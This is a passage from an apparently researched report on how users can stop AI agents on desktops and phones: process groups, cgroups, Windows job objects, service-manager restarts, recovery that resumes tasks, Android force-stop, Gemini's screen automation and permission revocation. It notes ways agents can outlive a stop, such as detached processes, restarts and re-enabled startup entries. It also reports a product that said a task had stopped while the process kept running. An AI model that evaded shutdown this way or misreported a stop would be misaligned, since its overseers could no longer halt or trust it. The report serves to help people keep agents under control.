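- A process with the right file permissions can move itself or others to a different group before the kill. Heo describes how an administrator can hand part of the hierarchy to a user, who can then move processes freely within that part but not out of it. An agent running under the user's account may have the same freedom. A boundary set by the administrator around the agent's own group would prevent this.
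- If the agent asks a program outside the group to start something, the new process belongs to that program's group. A request to the service manager to run a background job would have this effect.

On Linux, systemd puts each service in its own control group, so OpenClaw's gateway has its own group when it runs as a service. An agent launched by hand from a terminal may share the terminal's group, so killing that group could also close the user's other work.

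The closest Windows equivalent is a job object. According to Microsoft's *Job Objects*, a process that has joined a job can never leave it, and any child processes it creates in the ordinary way join by default. Microsoft's *TerminateJobObject function (jobapi2.h)* states that terminating a job ends every process in it and in any nested jobs, and that none of them can postpone or handle the termination.

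A developer can configure a job so that children start outside it, either automatically or when their parent requests it. Processes that a program creates through Windows' management interface, using the method Win32_Process.Create, also start outside the job. As with control groups, if a harness starts a process before adding it to the job, that process could create others outside the job in the meantime. Microsoft's *A more direct and mistake-free way of creating a process* describes how to start a process inside the job.

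A user generally can't call TerminateJobObject on a harness's job, because the caller needs a handle (a reference that Windows issues to a program), and another program can open the job only if the developer named it. The developer can make that call unnecessary by setting the job to end all its processes when its last handle closes. If only the harness holds a handle, killing the harness closes that handle, and Windows ends everything else in the job. Microsoft's *Destroying all child processes (and grandchildren) when the parent exits* (2013) demonstrates this and warns developers not to let a child inherit the handle, because the child's copy would keep the job open after the parent ended.

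Microsoft uses this setting in the command-line tool for Aspire, its toolkit for building applications. Comments in the tool's source file *WindowsConsoleProcessJob.cs* describe the job as a safety net for when the tool itself crashes. An agent's harness could use the setting in the same way. On Windows, whether killing the harness also ends its child processes may therefore depend on whether the developer used this setting.

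On macOS, Apple offers no public equivalent of control groups or job objects. Users have signals, process groups and Activity Monitor, whose Quit button sends a program a request to close and whose Force Quit button ends it immediately. None of these reliably ends a detached server along with the harness, so the user has to find the server separately. A user who sets up a container or virtual machine first and runs the agent inside it can end everything in it at once.

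| Method | System | What it ends | What it can miss | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killing one process | All | The process named | All its children | None |
| Killing a process group | Linux, macOS | Processes still in the group | Detached processes and those under another account | Usually none, as shells create the groups |
| cgroup.kill | Linux | The group and all groups inside it | Processes started before the harness joined, moved out beforehand, or started by an outside program | Start the harness in its own group |
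| Ending a job object | Windows | The job and all jobs inside it | Processes allowed to start outside the job, or created through the management interface | The harness's developer creates the job |

### What agent products do when told to stop a task

Agent products often have their own controls for stopping a command running in the background. Li and colleagues tested these controls in three coding agents by telling each one to stop a task and then checking whether the process had ended.

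They ran Claude Code 2.1.289, Codex CLI 0.160.0 and Gemini CLI 0.62.0 in fresh Linux containers with no route to the internet. The agents ran non-interactively, with the task given on the command line and nobody at the keyboard. For this test a script replaced the model and issued each product's own tool calls, so the result didn't depend on whether a model chose to cooperate. The researchers judged the outcome from the state of the container and not from what the tools reported. They ran the test five times per product, with the same result each time:

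| Product | Result of the stop |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running as a child of process 1 |
| Codex CLI | Stopped the right process by sending Ctrl-C to the task's terminal session |
| Gemini CLI | Could list background processes but had no tool to stop them |

Li and colleagues trace the problem to task numbers that refer to a wrapper process, which the harness starts around the actual command. In the web application example, this would mean ending shell 4120 and reporting that server 4122 had stopped. Claude Code's failure is especially awkward because the task also disappears from the product's list, so nothing in the product shows the user that anything is still running. Gemini CLI's task numbers also refer to a wrapper shell, so killing the listed process by hand might leave the actual command running.

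Codex CLI's success is also limited because Ctrl-C sends SIGINT, which a program can ignore, and the paper reports no test with a program that does. A more robust control would send SIGINT or SIGTERM first, wait a few seconds, and then send SIGKILL.

Li and colleagues claim only that they saw no exceptions in five runs, because five out of five is statistically compatible with a true rate as low as 57%. The runs were scripted and should give the same result every time, so they are good evidence that the fault exists in that version and setup but no evidence of how often users run into it. The experiment also doesn't cover someone pressing a stop button in the interactive version, or anything on Windows or macOS. The researchers have notified the vendors, so later versions may behave differently.

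Some argue that agents need a task number that covers a process and all its descendants, and that the harness should verify that they have stopped. Linux already has most of what this would take. A harness could start each task in its own control group, end it with `cgroup.kill`, and report success only once the group's "populated" field reads 0, which means no live processes remain in it.

### What users have reported

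Users on product forums have reported similar failures outside the laboratory. Each post describes one person's experience, so the posts show what can go wrong but not how often.

In May 2026, a user of the code editor Cursor found that closing it had not ended four test runs its agent had started. They had been running for 19 to more than 25 hours, each using about a full processor core. The report, *Agent shell commands survive after Cursor closes, leaving orphaned high-CPU processes in WSL*, concerns version 3.5.17 on Windows with WSL, a Microsoft system for running Linux programs inside Windows. The processes had no terminal, and their parent was WSL's "/init" process, much like the detached server in the example.

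A reply in the thread calls this a known bug, in which the program that sets up the sandbox can hang and the agent tries again without cleaning up the earlier attempt. The suggested workaround is to turn that sandbox off, which avoids the hard-to-stop process but leaves fewer limits on what the agent's processes can do. The reply also suggests killing every process whose command line contains "bun test", the command the agent had run. This finds orphaned processes that have lost their link to the harness, but it would also end any matching tests the user had started.

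In *Completed Agent terminal tasks remain Running and leave uncancellable high-CPU log processes*, a Mac user reports that the stop and cancel buttons in Google's Antigravity 2.3.1 had no visible effect on tasks that appeared to have finished. According to the user, the agent had run Python tests, but the leftover processes were named "log" in Activity Monitor and had to be force-quit one by one. A search for "python" would have missed them, so it helps to sort the list by processor use or start time as well as searching by name.

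Quitting an agent normally doesn't always end all of its processes. According to *Cursor-agent (cursor cli) continues to run after exiting*, a September 2025 version of Cursor's command-line agent left a worker process running on Linux after the user pressed Ctrl-C twice or typed the quit command, even though the main process had exited.

A program can also make the opposite error and list agents as running after they have finished. In *Zombie "Working" subagent tasks cannot be stopped or dismissed*, a Windows user of Cursor 3.9.8 describes a panel that kept showing helper agents as "Working" although they had finished and no process was running. The "Stop All" button did nothing, and the entries were still there after a full restart of the program. They were out-of-date entries in Cursor's records, not zombie processes in the operating system's sense.

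In all these cases, the operating system's process list showed more reliably than the product's display whether the agent was running. If an agent's processes disappear from that list and then return with new process IDs, the kill worked but something is restarting them.

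## Keeping a stopped agent from starting again

The program that restarts a killed agent is usually a service manager. Service managers restart backup tools, file servers and other background programs when they crash, and they often do the same when a program is killed. Meeting the third stop condition, that nothing restarts, therefore requires changing the service manager's instructions as well as ending the processes.

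### Why a killed program comes back

On Linux, systemd reads a configuration file, called a unit file, for each service. The file's Restart setting determines which kinds of exit lead to a restart. According to the systemd manual, the default is no restart, but the recommended setting for long-running services is "on-failure".

With the Restart setting "on-failure", systemd counts an exit caused by SIGTERM or SIGINT as clean and leaves the service off. It counts an exit caused by SIGKILL, a more forceful signal, as a failure and restarts the service, by default after 100 milliseconds. With "always", it restarts the service in both cases. But systemd does not restart a service that the user stopped with `systemctl stop`, whatever the Restart setting, because that command goes to systemd itself.

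The sample unit in OpenClaw's *Linux app* sets the restart policy to "always" with a five-second delay, so killing the gateway from a process list would stop it for about five seconds. The unit also allows at most five starts in 60 seconds. Someone who killed the gateway six times within a minute could exhaust that limit, but the agent might act between kills.

On macOS, the KeepAlive setting makes the service manager, launchd, start a program again after it exits. The RunAtLoad setting makes launchd start the program as soon as it loads the program's entry, which for a user's own background programs happens at login. Windows can restart a failed service, and its Task Scheduler can retry a failed task. Login items open a program when the user logs in but don't normally reopen it if it ends.

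### Ending, disabling and removing

Each of these mechanisms has three levels of "off". Ending the running copy leaves the start-up entry in place. Disabling the entry prevents automatic starts, including after a reboot, but someone can enable it again. Removing the entry leaves the service manager with nothing to start.

| Mechanism | After ending the running copy, it can return | To disable it | To remove it |
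|---|---|---|---|
| systemd service | At the next boot or login | `systemctl disable` | Disable it, then delete the unit file |
| launchd entry | At the next login, if unloaded with `launchctl bootout` | `launchctl disable` | Unload it, then delete its settings file |
| Windows service | At the next boot, if its start-up type is Automatic | Set the start-up type to Disabled | Uninstall the service |
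| Windows scheduled task | At its next trigger, such as a time, a boot or a login | Disable the task | Delete the task |
| Login item | At the next login | Switch it off in system settings | Remove it from the list |

Disabling a startup entry doesn't necessarily end the copy already running, so a lasting stop requires disabling the entry and ending the running copy. On Linux, `systemctl disable --now` does both for a systemd service. Another program can still start a disabled service, but masking the service prevents that and also blocks manual starts.

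An agent that runs under the user's account can usually create or re-enable that user's start-up entries, so it is safer to check them again after all the agent's processes have ended.

### OpenClaw's gateway on each system

OpenClaw's gateway starts automatically through a different mechanism on each system. On Linux, it uses a systemd service that normally belongs to the user. On macOS, it uses a LaunchAgent, a background program that launchd runs for one user. On Windows, according to OpenClaw's *Windows*, the installer creates a scheduled task that starts at boot and at login, and can run before anyone logs in. If Windows refuses permission for that task, the installer instead creates one that needs a login or adds an entry to the Startup folder.

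According to OpenClaw, when the gateway runs as a service on a Mac, launchd keeps it running after the user quits the app. Turning off the app's "OpenClaw Active" switch uninstalls the LaunchAgent, which stops the gateway from starting again.

The command `openclaw gateway stop` has different effects on the three systems, according to OpenClaw's *Manage the Gateway service*:

- On Linux, it asks systemd to stop the service. The gateway stays off until someone starts it or until the next login or boot.
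- On macOS, it unloads the LaunchAgent for the current boot session only. Adding `--disable` keeps the gateway off through reboots, until someone explicitly starts it. This option exists only on macOS.
- On Windows, it asks the gateway to finish and exit, and ends its process tree if it is too old or unresponsive to comply. The boot and login triggers remain unless the user also disables the task.

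On macOS, OpenClaw rejects stop and uninstall commands that come from inside the gateway's own process tree, according to OpenClaw's *Restart and supervision*. The agent's shell is part of that tree, so the user needs to run these commands in a separate terminal rather than ask the agent to run them. A user can also request a stop through the gateway's chat, but the reply "Scheduled Gateway stop" confirms only that the stop is scheduled. If systemd then rejects the stop, the gateway may restart within the same process.

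`openclaw gateway uninstall` removes the start-up entry and its launcher, but keeps the configuration, plugins, saved sessions and working files. The broader `openclaw uninstall` lets the user choose what to remove, and OpenClaw preselects only the gateway service. Accepting that default stops the gateway from starting again, but the old sessions can still be there if the user later reinstalls OpenClaw.

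Deleting the program before removing its background service can make the service harder to remove. OpenClaw's *Uninstall* has separate instructions for when the command-line tool is gone but the service is still running. The user then has to remove the service through systemd, launchd or Task Scheduler. Each named profile (a separate OpenClaw setup on the same machine) has its own service, so removing one leaves the others in place.

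### What a restarted gateway resumes

A restarted gateway may also resume the interrupted task. OpenClaw's *Restart recovery* describes how this works in versions after 2026.10.9. During an orderly shutdown, the gateway records which conversations were active. At the next start, it sends each interrupted agent a message that includes the words "Resume your work" and tells the agent to check the current state of files and outside actions before repeating anything.

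The gateway can't record anything when SIGKILL ends it, but it has usually saved a marker at the start of each run. When it next starts, it finds the runs that never finished and sends them the same instruction to carry on. If systemd restarts the gateway five seconds after a kill, an agent that was deleting mail could be told to continue.

Messages still waiting in the queue also survive a restart. Suppose the mailbox owner types "leave the rest where they are", sees no reaction and kills the gateway. If the message was still queued, the restarted gateway tells the agent to resume before delivering the owner's message.

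According to OpenClaw's service manual, an ordinary stop requested through chat schedules no recovery, but the more detailed recovery page doesn't include this exception. It is therefore safer to assume that the work will resume. To prevent that, the user can cancel the run, check that the conversation is idle, and then stop the gateway, since OpenClaw doesn't resume idle, archived or deleted conversations.

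A frozen gateway can also restart without anyone intervening. If its main thread makes no progress for five minutes, a second thread kills the process with SIGKILL so that the service manager will restart it, and the agent may then resume work.

### Claude Code sessions that outlive their window

Claude Code has its own equivalent of a service manager, called the supervisor. A session started by typing `claude` in a terminal ends when the terminal closes. The supervisor manages background sessions, which Anthropic says keep running after the user closes the list of sessions or the terminal. A user who presses Ctrl-C twice or types `/exit` while viewing a background session only disconnects from it. Typing `/stop` ends the session.

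If a background session's process exits unexpectedly, the supervisor starts it again. The exception is a session that the user moved into the background from an open conversation. Killing that session's process marks it as stopped, so the supervisor doesn't restart it. Anthropic describes no such exception for a session that began in the background, so the supervisor may restart it after a kill. The product's own stop command works for both kinds of session.

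When a session's process stops, background commands and helper agents it started can carry over to the session's next process. Deleting the session ends them, and a setting can make them end when the process stops. But deleting a session from the list can also remove the separate working copy of the code that Claude made for it, including uncommitted changes. The conversation stays on disk and can be resumed.

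Claude Code's release notes record two failures in which a stop did not last. In one, Anthropic fixed `claude stop` "being silently undone" when it coincided with a restart. The note doesn't explain the mechanism, but a race like this could happen as follows:

1. A session's process fails, and the supervisor decides to replace it.
2. The user issues the stop, which applies to the old process.
3. The supervisor starts the replacement without checking whether the user has since asked for a stop.

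In Claude Code, if a background session stalled after its user had cancelled a turn with Esc, the restarted session ran the cancelled turn again. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.200, which Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.200 to v2.1.201 Major Updates* (2026) covered in early July. Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* lists a similar fix for cloud and remotely controlled sessions, where a reply that the user had stopped at a permission prompt ran again after the session restarted.

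The notes don't include how often these bugs occurred. In all three, a restart didn't account for an earlier decision by the user. To prevent this, a harness has to save the stop where the restarting program will check for it immediately before launching anything.

### Schedules and timers

An agent with no running process may still have work scheduled. A timer that exists only inside an app can fire only while the computer is awake and the app is open, so quitting the app at least suspends it. Claude Code's `/loop` command, which repeats a task, works this way in an ordinary terminal session. But in a background session, the supervisor counts a pending loop as active work and keeps the process alive, so the next round starts on time even with every window closed.

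Until November 2026, Claude Code scheduled a fallback wake-up for loops that set their own pace, so a loop could continue even when the agent had not asked for another round. These loops now end unless the agent reschedules them, though users can restore the old behaviour (Anthropic, 2026).

OpenClaw keeps its scheduled jobs in the gateway. The jobs persist across restarts and have their own rules for catching up on missed runs. Stopping the gateway suspends them, but starting it again, even for an unrelated reason, resumes them.

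An agent may also have added a job to the operating system's own scheduler, such as cron on Linux or Task Scheduler on Windows. That job can start without the agent's harness, and uninstalling the agent may leave it behind. The user has to look for it in the scheduler.

### Sleep, logging out, restarting and powering off

| Action | Effect on programs on the device | What can bring the agent back |
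|---|---|---|
| Locking the screen | None | It never stopped |
| Sleep | Pauses them | Waking the computer |
| Logging out | Ends most of the user's programs, but not all background services | The next login |
| Restarting | Ends them all | Start-up entries, at boot or login |
| Powering off | Normally ends them all | The same entries, once someone turns the computer on |

Sleep pauses an agent rather than stopping it, and some laptops also wake briefly by themselves. Claude Code's background sessions continue after the laptop wakes. OpenClaw's gateway detects the gap left by sleep within about 30 seconds and renews its messaging connections once it is idle.

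Logging out is less predictable. On Linux, systemd normally stops a user's services at logout, including the gateway. But *Onboard*, a code change from when OpenClaw was called Clawdbot, made the set-up process turn on "lingering", which keeps a user's services running when nobody is logged in and lets them start at boot. On a Mac, a LaunchAgent normally stops at logout and starts again at the next login. On Windows, the gateway's usual task doesn't depend on a login, so logging out may not stop it.

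A restart ends every process, including detached ones that a search of the process tree would miss. But it then runs the start-up entries, so a gateway that starts at boot may be working again before its owner has typed a password. Claude Code's background sessions, by contrast, stop at shutdown, and their saved conversations restart when the user opens the session or replies to it. After the shutdown, the list shows these sessions as failed, or as stopped if they last made progress more than 48 hours earlier. Anthropic tells users to send a message asking the session to continue the interrupted work.

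Powering off a computer stops an agent running on it until the computer is turned on again, although anything running on a provider's servers may continue. On Windows, Restart can be more thorough than Shut down because, when Fast Startup is on, Windows saves the system's own session, including background services, to disk at shutdown and restores it at the next start.

Someone who has switched off a computer in a hurry can disconnect it from the network before turning it back on, for example by unplugging the cable or switching off the router. An agent that uses a remote model then can't reach it while the person disables the agent's start-up entry. Disconnecting does not stop an agent that uses a local model, or any script that an agent has scheduled.

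## Stopping an agent on a phone

Stopping a desktop agent for good means finding its processes, ending them and disabling whatever restarts them. On an Android phone, the Force stop button does all of this for most apps. Phones can offer this because the operating system keeps each app separate and controls when it may run.

### Why phones have more power over apps

Android and iOS restrict each app with a sandbox. Desktop agents share their user's account, but Android gives each app its own Linux user account, so the kernel's ordinary account rules prevent one app from reading another's private files or ending its processes. iOS confines each app to its own storage area and doesn't let it start separate programs.

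The sandbox makes an agent's processes easier to find. On Android, any process the agent starts itself runs under the app's account, even if it detaches from its parent. Android also uses control groups to end an app along with its child processes. On an iPhone, an agent can't start a detached server, so it can't leave one running.

Phone operating systems also pause or end apps that nobody is using, to save battery and memory, whereas a desktop program generally keeps running until it finishes its work or something ends it. To run in the background, a phone app has to use a mechanism that the system provides, such as a scheduled job, and the system can switch that mechanism off.

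The sandbox also restricts what agents can do. An ordinary app can't tap buttons in a food delivery app, so an agent that orders dinner needs special access. The kind of access affects how its owner can stop the agent.

### Three ways to stop an Android app

Suppose someone installs an agent app that checks their mailbox every hour. The app also runs a foreground service, which is background work that Android requires apps to announce with a notification.

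Swiping the app off the recent-apps screen is the least reliable way to stop it. Wang (2013), in a ticket for the Titanium app-building toolkit, wrote that swiping ends an app's background processes but not its running services. A developer's question, *App keeps running when foreground service is stopped last*, also describes an app with a foreground service surviving the swipe. These are two developers' observations, and the effect of clearing apps may vary widely between phones. CommonsWare's *Random Musings on the Android 15 Developer Preview 2* (2024) reports that some devices come with task managers that force-stop apps instead of only ending their processes.

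Since Android 13, the notification drawer has also had an "Active apps" list, which shows apps with a foreground service, each with a Stop button. Google's *Handle user-initiated stopping of apps running foreground services* explains that this button removes the whole app from memory, but that scheduled jobs and alarms still run at their usual times. Pressing Stop would therefore end the mailbox agent at once, but it could restart for its next hourly check.

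The app gets no warning when the user presses Stop, so it can't finish its current step. According to Google's *Foreground Services (FGS) Task Manager*, an older version of the same guidance, the app can find out at its next start that the user stopped it. A careful harness would check for this before resuming an interrupted task. Some apps can run a foreground service without appearing in the list, and others appear without a Stop button.

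Force stop, on each app's settings page, goes further. It ends the app, cancels its jobs and alarms, and puts it in a "stopped" state that lasts through a reboot. Google's *Behavior changes*, the notes for Android 15, says that only a direct or indirect action by the user should lift this state. Android 15 also began cancelling the app's pending intents, which are tokens that let other programs, such as a home-screen widget, trigger an action in the app later. The app's widgets turn grey until the user next opens the app.

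Opening the agent to check that it has stopped would undo the Force stop. Android then sends the app the same notice that apps receive after a reboot, so it can set up its timers again. Indirect user action can also undo a Force stop, and Google's examples include using the app's widget, sharing something to it or choosing it as live wallpaper. It is unclear from these examples whether a request from another agent would count.

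### Suspension and force-quitting on an iPhone

When someone switches away from an iPhone app, iOS gives the app a few seconds to finish up, and the app can ask for more time, usually about half a minute in total. iOS then suspends the app. A suspended app stays in memory but runs no code, and if iOS needs the memory, it can remove the app without notice.

An agent whose harness runs inside an iPhone app stops acting soon after the user leaves the app, because iOS suspends it unless it qualifies for an exception. For example, apps can keep running to play audio or follow the user's location. They can also request short periods of background refresh, but iOS chooses when these happen. An upload already handed to the system can continue while the app is suspended.

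Force-quitting an app, by swiping it up out of the app switcher, ends it and cancels uploads of this kind. iOS then generally doesn't launch the app in the background until the user opens it or restarts the phone, though some location apps are an exception. An Android app, by contrast, stays stopped after a restart.

| Action | What it ends | What can start the app again |
|---|---|---|
| Android: swiping the app away | Varies, and a foreground service may continue | Scheduled jobs, alarms, push messages or the user |
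| Android: Stop in "Active apps" | The whole app | Scheduled jobs, alarms, push messages or the user |
| Android: Force stop | The whole app, its jobs and its alarms | The user opening or otherwise using the app |
| iOS: switching to another app | Nothing at first, then iOS suspends the app | The user, background refresh or a push message |
| iOS: force-quitting | The app and its background transfers | The user, or the system after a restart |

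### Gemini's screen automation

Agents that come with the phone work differently. In February 2026, Google announced that its assistant Gemini could operate other apps on Samsung's Galaxy S26 series and some Pixel 10 phones. *The Intelligent OS* (McCullough, 2026) described a beta for food delivery, grocery and ride-hailing apps in the US and Korea.

If the user asks Gemini to reorder last week's pizza, Gemini opens the restaurant's app on a virtual display, a second screen that exists only in software. It taps through the order there while the user does something else. According to Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*, the task continues even if the user closes the chat.

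A notification shows the task's progress and has a "Stop task" button. In the chat, the user has to tap "Stop response" and then "Stop task", and tapping only the first may leave the task running. "View progress" opens a live view of the virtual display, where the user can tap "Take control" and finish the steps by hand.

heise's *Gemini for Android becomes agentic* mentions that users can also pause a task. Google's instructions describe pausing only as something Gemini does itself, for example before entering a password or completing a transaction. Taking control is probably the closest thing to a pause button.

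heise also reported that payment stays with the user. Google is more cautious and warns that Gemini could complete a purchase without permission. Its wording is that Gemini "may pause" and "aims to ask", so this protection seems to depend on Gemini recognising that it has reached a payment step. An app that reorders and pays with a single tap would leave little room for error.

Stopping the task leaves the app as it was at that moment. Google notes that items can remain in the cart, so the user should check it before ordering again.

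### When an app exposes its own functions

Gemini operates an app's screen only when it has no more direct route. AppFunctions provides one such route by letting an app's developer publish a list of named functions, such as "create note", that an agent can call. These functions do the same job as the tools in a desktop harness. Google's *Overview of AppFunctions* states that AppFunctions requires Android 16 or later, and that only authorised system assistants can call the functions of other apps. Developers can make their functions available to Gemini through a preview programme.

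utzcoz (2026), in *Android Intelligent OS Core Modules*, an independent reading of Android's source code from March, traces what happens in a call:

1. The agent finds a suitable function in an index on the phone and asks Android to run it.
2. Android checks the agent's permission, any company policy and whether the function is switched on.
3. Android connects to the app, which runs the function and returns a result.
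4. Android records the call, including which agent called which app and for how long, and keeps the record for seven days.

According to Google's *android.app.appfunctions*, the system wakes the app to carry out the call if it isn't already running. Someone who has pressed Stop next to a notes app could therefore find it running again because an agent called it to save a note.

An agent can cancel a call to an app's function, and Android cancels it automatically if the agent's process dies. Cancelling only sends the app a signal, and the app's own code has to respond to it. By default, Android disconnects from the app after five seconds, whether or not the app has responded. In this report's terms, the cancellation is a stop request to the app, even when an enforced stop of the agent triggered it. The user also has no live view of the function, because it runs in the background without showing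 the app's screen.

Google's screen automation setting doesn't cover this route. Turning screen automation off leaves Gemini's "Connected Apps" available, and those have settings of their own.

### When the agent operates the app's screen

The other route is Computer Control, the part of Android that provides the virtual display. It lets an assistant take screenshots of an app, work out what to do next and send taps, swipes and text. The app's developer doesn't have to change anything.

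According to Google's *Android Computer Control*, only assistants that the phone's manufacturer has installed and that hold a privileged permission can use the Computer Control feature. Android Authority's *Android’s new Computer Control feature shows the Rabbit R1 was ahead* (2025) reports that, in pre-release code, Android grants this permission only to apps signed with a certificate on a built-in list. An agent downloaded from an app store can't get the permission just by asking the user.

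The assistant also needs the user's approval. When it requests a session, which can cover up to six apps, Android shows its own dialog, where the user can allow that one session, allow all future ones or refuse. Google currently allows one active session at a time, whereas the code that utzcoz read in March allowed five.

After a stop, an assistant set to "Always allow" can start another session without a new dialog, while "Ask every time" gives the user another chance to refuse. 9to5Google's *Android 16 QPR3 adds ‘Screen automation’ on Pixel 10 for ‘computer use’* found that "Ask every time" was the default in a beta. Android checks this approval when a session starts, so switching to "Don't allow" may not end a session already under way. Stopping the task before changing the setting is safer.

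According to utzcoz, a session ends when the assistant closes it, the assistant's process dies or the system ends it. The user can also end it by opening the app that the agent is operating and choosing to stop the task in the warning that Android shows. This closes the virtual device on which the app is running. Because the warning comes from Android, not Gemini, this should work as an enforced stop even if Gemini's own "Stop task" button doesn't respond.

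If the user takes control instead, the automated apps move from the virtual display to the user's own screen, according to Android source code published by e Foundation. The apps stay open, and any cart or half-written message remains as the agent left it.

Locking the phone doesn't reliably stop a session. Android won't start one on a locked phone, but Android Authority found that an assistant can request that the virtual display stay unlocked after the phone locks. Code described in Android Authority's *Locked device?* (2026) suggests that Google is working on broader automation of locked phones, though such code doesn't always become a released feature.

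### The state of Android 17

Android 17 reached Pixel phones on 16 June 2026, according to Bayton's *New in Android 17 for enterprise*, and other manufacturers are due to follow from late in the third quarter. Android 17 includes a framework for agents that automate apps, but the developer tools are still changing. Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* calls Computer Control an "upcoming" API.

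Employers can also restrict agents on Android phones. By default, agents can't automate apps in a work profile, the separate area that holds a company's apps on an employee's phone. On phones that a company fully manages, automation is on by default, but an administrator can disable it. An agent can't override that policy, and the policy doesn't depend on the employee noticing a problem and reacting in time.

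### Siri's actions in iOS 27

iOS 27 came out on 14 September 2026 with Siri AI, a rebuilt version of Apple's assistant, as Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026) had announced. On Apple's *macOS 27* page, the company attributes its absence from iPhones in the European Union at launch to the Digital Markets Act.

Siri acts in other apps through app intents, which are named actions that developers expose, much like AppFunctions. On 3 November, Apple opened a preview that lets developers add custom actions and skills with several steps. *Apple Opens Siri AI App Integrations to All Developers* (Levytam, 2026) reported that App Store submissions would open in spring. Siri is also due to get more control over Apple's own apps no earlier than spring 2027, according to *Siri AI won't get more control of Apple apps until Spring 2027* (AppleInsider, 2026).

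An app intent generally has 30 seconds to run, though macOS sets no fixed limit, according to an Apple engineer in Apple Developer Forums' *Handling Long-Running Background Actions and Network Sync in App Intents*. An app intent that hangs on an iPhone will therefore usually end without anyone pressing a button. The limit can also cut off a legitimate task halfway, as happened to a photo upload in an Apple demonstration.

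iOS 27 lets developers request more time for such tasks. Crosley, in *App Intents in iOS 27*, describes how the system then shows the task's progress on the lock screen, with a stop button. Apple requires the app to keep reporting progress, and the system can end the task early if the reports stop. This catches a frozen task, but an app that is steadily doing the wrong thing can keep reporting progress.

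Developers can also mark items as shared or public, and iOS then asks the user to confirm before an action changes them. If a developer doesn't mark an item, the user doesn't get that extra check.

### Are phones easier to stop?

An agent that is an ordinary Android app is much easier to stop than one on a desktop. Force stop can meet the first three stop conditions for everything running inside the app: no new action, no running work and no restart. It doesn't meet the fourth, because the app keeps its permissions and saved credentials. This assessment rests mainly on Google's documentation of the feature, not on tests like those Li and colleagues ran on desktop agents.

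Force-stopping is a weaker option for an assistant that comes with the phone. Gemini's automation runs through the Google app, which also handles search and other tasks. Force-stopping that app should end a Computer Control session, since the session closes when the assistant's process ends. But a long press of the power button can start Gemini again, and a standing approval would still apply. Stopping the task and then withdrawing the approval is more precise, and it leaves the rest of the Google app working.

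The user may also stop the agent too late. Suppose Gemini calls a function in the restaurant's app, and that app sends the order to the restaurant. Stopping Gemini cancels the call, but the restaurant already has the order. Force-stopping the restaurant's app wouldn't help either, and might make it harder to find the cancel button. The user has to cancel with the restaurant. A 30-second limit on actions gives little protection here, because placing an order takes much less time.

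Agents from other developers can't normally use Computer Control, so some rely on accessibility access, which Android created to help people with disabilities operate their phones. It can let an app read the screen and tap buttons in other apps. These agents work on the phone's real screen. Android has no Computer Control session to close, and no virtual display keeps the agents away from other apps. According to Android Authority, Google used accessibility access and screen recording for an early demonstration of its own phone agent.

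Force stop still works on an agent of this kind. If the agent depends on screen recording, the user can interrupt it more quickly by locking the phone or tapping an indicator in the status bar, either of which ends the recording on recent versions of Android. An agent that reads the screen only through accessibility access doesn't need the recording, so the user has to stop the app or withdraw that access.

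None of these controls can stop an agent that runs on another machine and only takes instructions from the phone. Yue was using her phone to message OpenClaw, which was running on her Mac mini, so force-stopping the messaging app would not have stopped the agent from deleting her mail.

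## Withdrawing permissions the operating system has granted

An agent keeps its permissions after its owner kills or force-stops it. If something restarts it, it can read the same folders and control the same apps as before. Revoking the permissions is a step towards the fourth stop condition, that the agent's access has lapsed. Owners can also revoke permissions while the agent is running. Depending on the system and the permission, the operating system may then end the program, refuse its next request, or let it keep using whatever it already has open.

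### Why an open file stays open

A program has to open a file before reading it. When it does, the Linux or macOS kernel checks the file's ordinary permissions and gives the process a file descriptor, a number that stands for the open file. Later reads use the descriptor, and the kernel normally doesn't check the permissions again. Windows does much the same with handles.

Suppose a script started by the mailbox agent is working through two exported mail files:

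1. At 10:00, the script opens the first file. The kernel checks the permissions and returns a descriptor.
2. At 10:01, the owner changes the permissions on both files so that the script's account can no longer read them.
3. At 10:02, the script reads another 50 messages from the first file. This works, because the file is already open.
4. At 10:03, the script tries to open the second file, and the kernel refuses.
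5. At 10:04, the owner kills the script, and the kernel closes the descriptor. A new copy of the script would have to open the first file again, and the kernel would refuse that too.

The withdrawal therefore takes full effect only once the process has ended. Deleting the first file at 10:01 wouldn't have helped, because on Linux and macOS a process can keep reading a file it already has open, even after the file is deleted.

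Revocation also can't recover what the agent has already read. By then, the harness will probably have sent the messages to the model.

### Android and iOS

Android grants some permissions automatically when the user installs an app. Internet access is one of these install-time permissions, and on most phones the user can't withdraw it. An agent app that has lost every other permission can still contact its model.

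To use more sensitive things, such as contacts, the camera and the microphone, an app needs a runtime permission, which it must request while it is running. If the user withdraws that permission in settings, Android ends the app's process. Unlike a Force stop, this leaves the app's scheduled jobs in place, so an agent that checks a mailbox every hour could start again for its next check, without the permission.

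Users can also grant one-time access to the camera, microphone or location by choosing "Only this time". This permission normally lapses soon after the user leaves the app. If the app started a foreground service while it was on screen, it can keep the permission until that service ends.

Special permissions cover more powerful abilities, such as reading all shared files or drawing over other apps, and have their own pages in settings. The effect of withdrawing one varies. If the user withdraws permission to set exact alarms, Android ends the app and cancels its exact alarms. If the user turns off accessibility access, Android stops the part of the app that reads the screen and taps buttons, but the rest of the app can keep running. Computer Control, which Gemini uses to operate other apps, has a separate approval.

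Android also resets the runtime permissions of apps that nobody has used for a few months, and recent versions stop those apps from running background jobs. These measures help with an agent that its owner has forgotten, but they act far too slowly to stop one that is misbehaving.

An iPhone app has to ask the user before it first uses something like the camera or contacts. If the user refuses, the app can't ask again, so the user has to change the answer in Settings. When the user changes one of these permissions, iOS generally ends the app if it is still in memory. For location, iOS instead stops supplying positions and notifies the app without ending it. This difference matters less than it would on a computer, because opening Settings usually leads iOS to suspend the agent's app anyway.

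On devices that an organisation manages, Apple lets administrators switch off access to the camera or microphone but not switch it on. An employer can therefore withdraw an agent's microphone access on all the phones it manages, but only each phone's user can grant that access.

### Windows

Windows has detailed permissions for apps that run in an app container, a type of sandbox. Most agents on Windows are ordinary desktop programs, which have few such limits. The privacy settings for the camera, microphone and location generally offer one switch for all desktop programs, and a program that installs its own driver may bypass that switch.

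Access to files is even harder to withdraw. A desktop agent normally runs under its user's account, so a rule that keeps the account out of a folder also keeps the user out. If the account owns the folder, the agent may also be able to undo the rule.

Windows has an optional setting called controlled folder access, which prevents programs that Windows doesn't trust from changing files in protected folders, but not from reading them. Users can add programs to its list of exceptions and remove them later. A newly added program can write to those folders only after it restarts, and a removed program may well keep its access until it restarts too.

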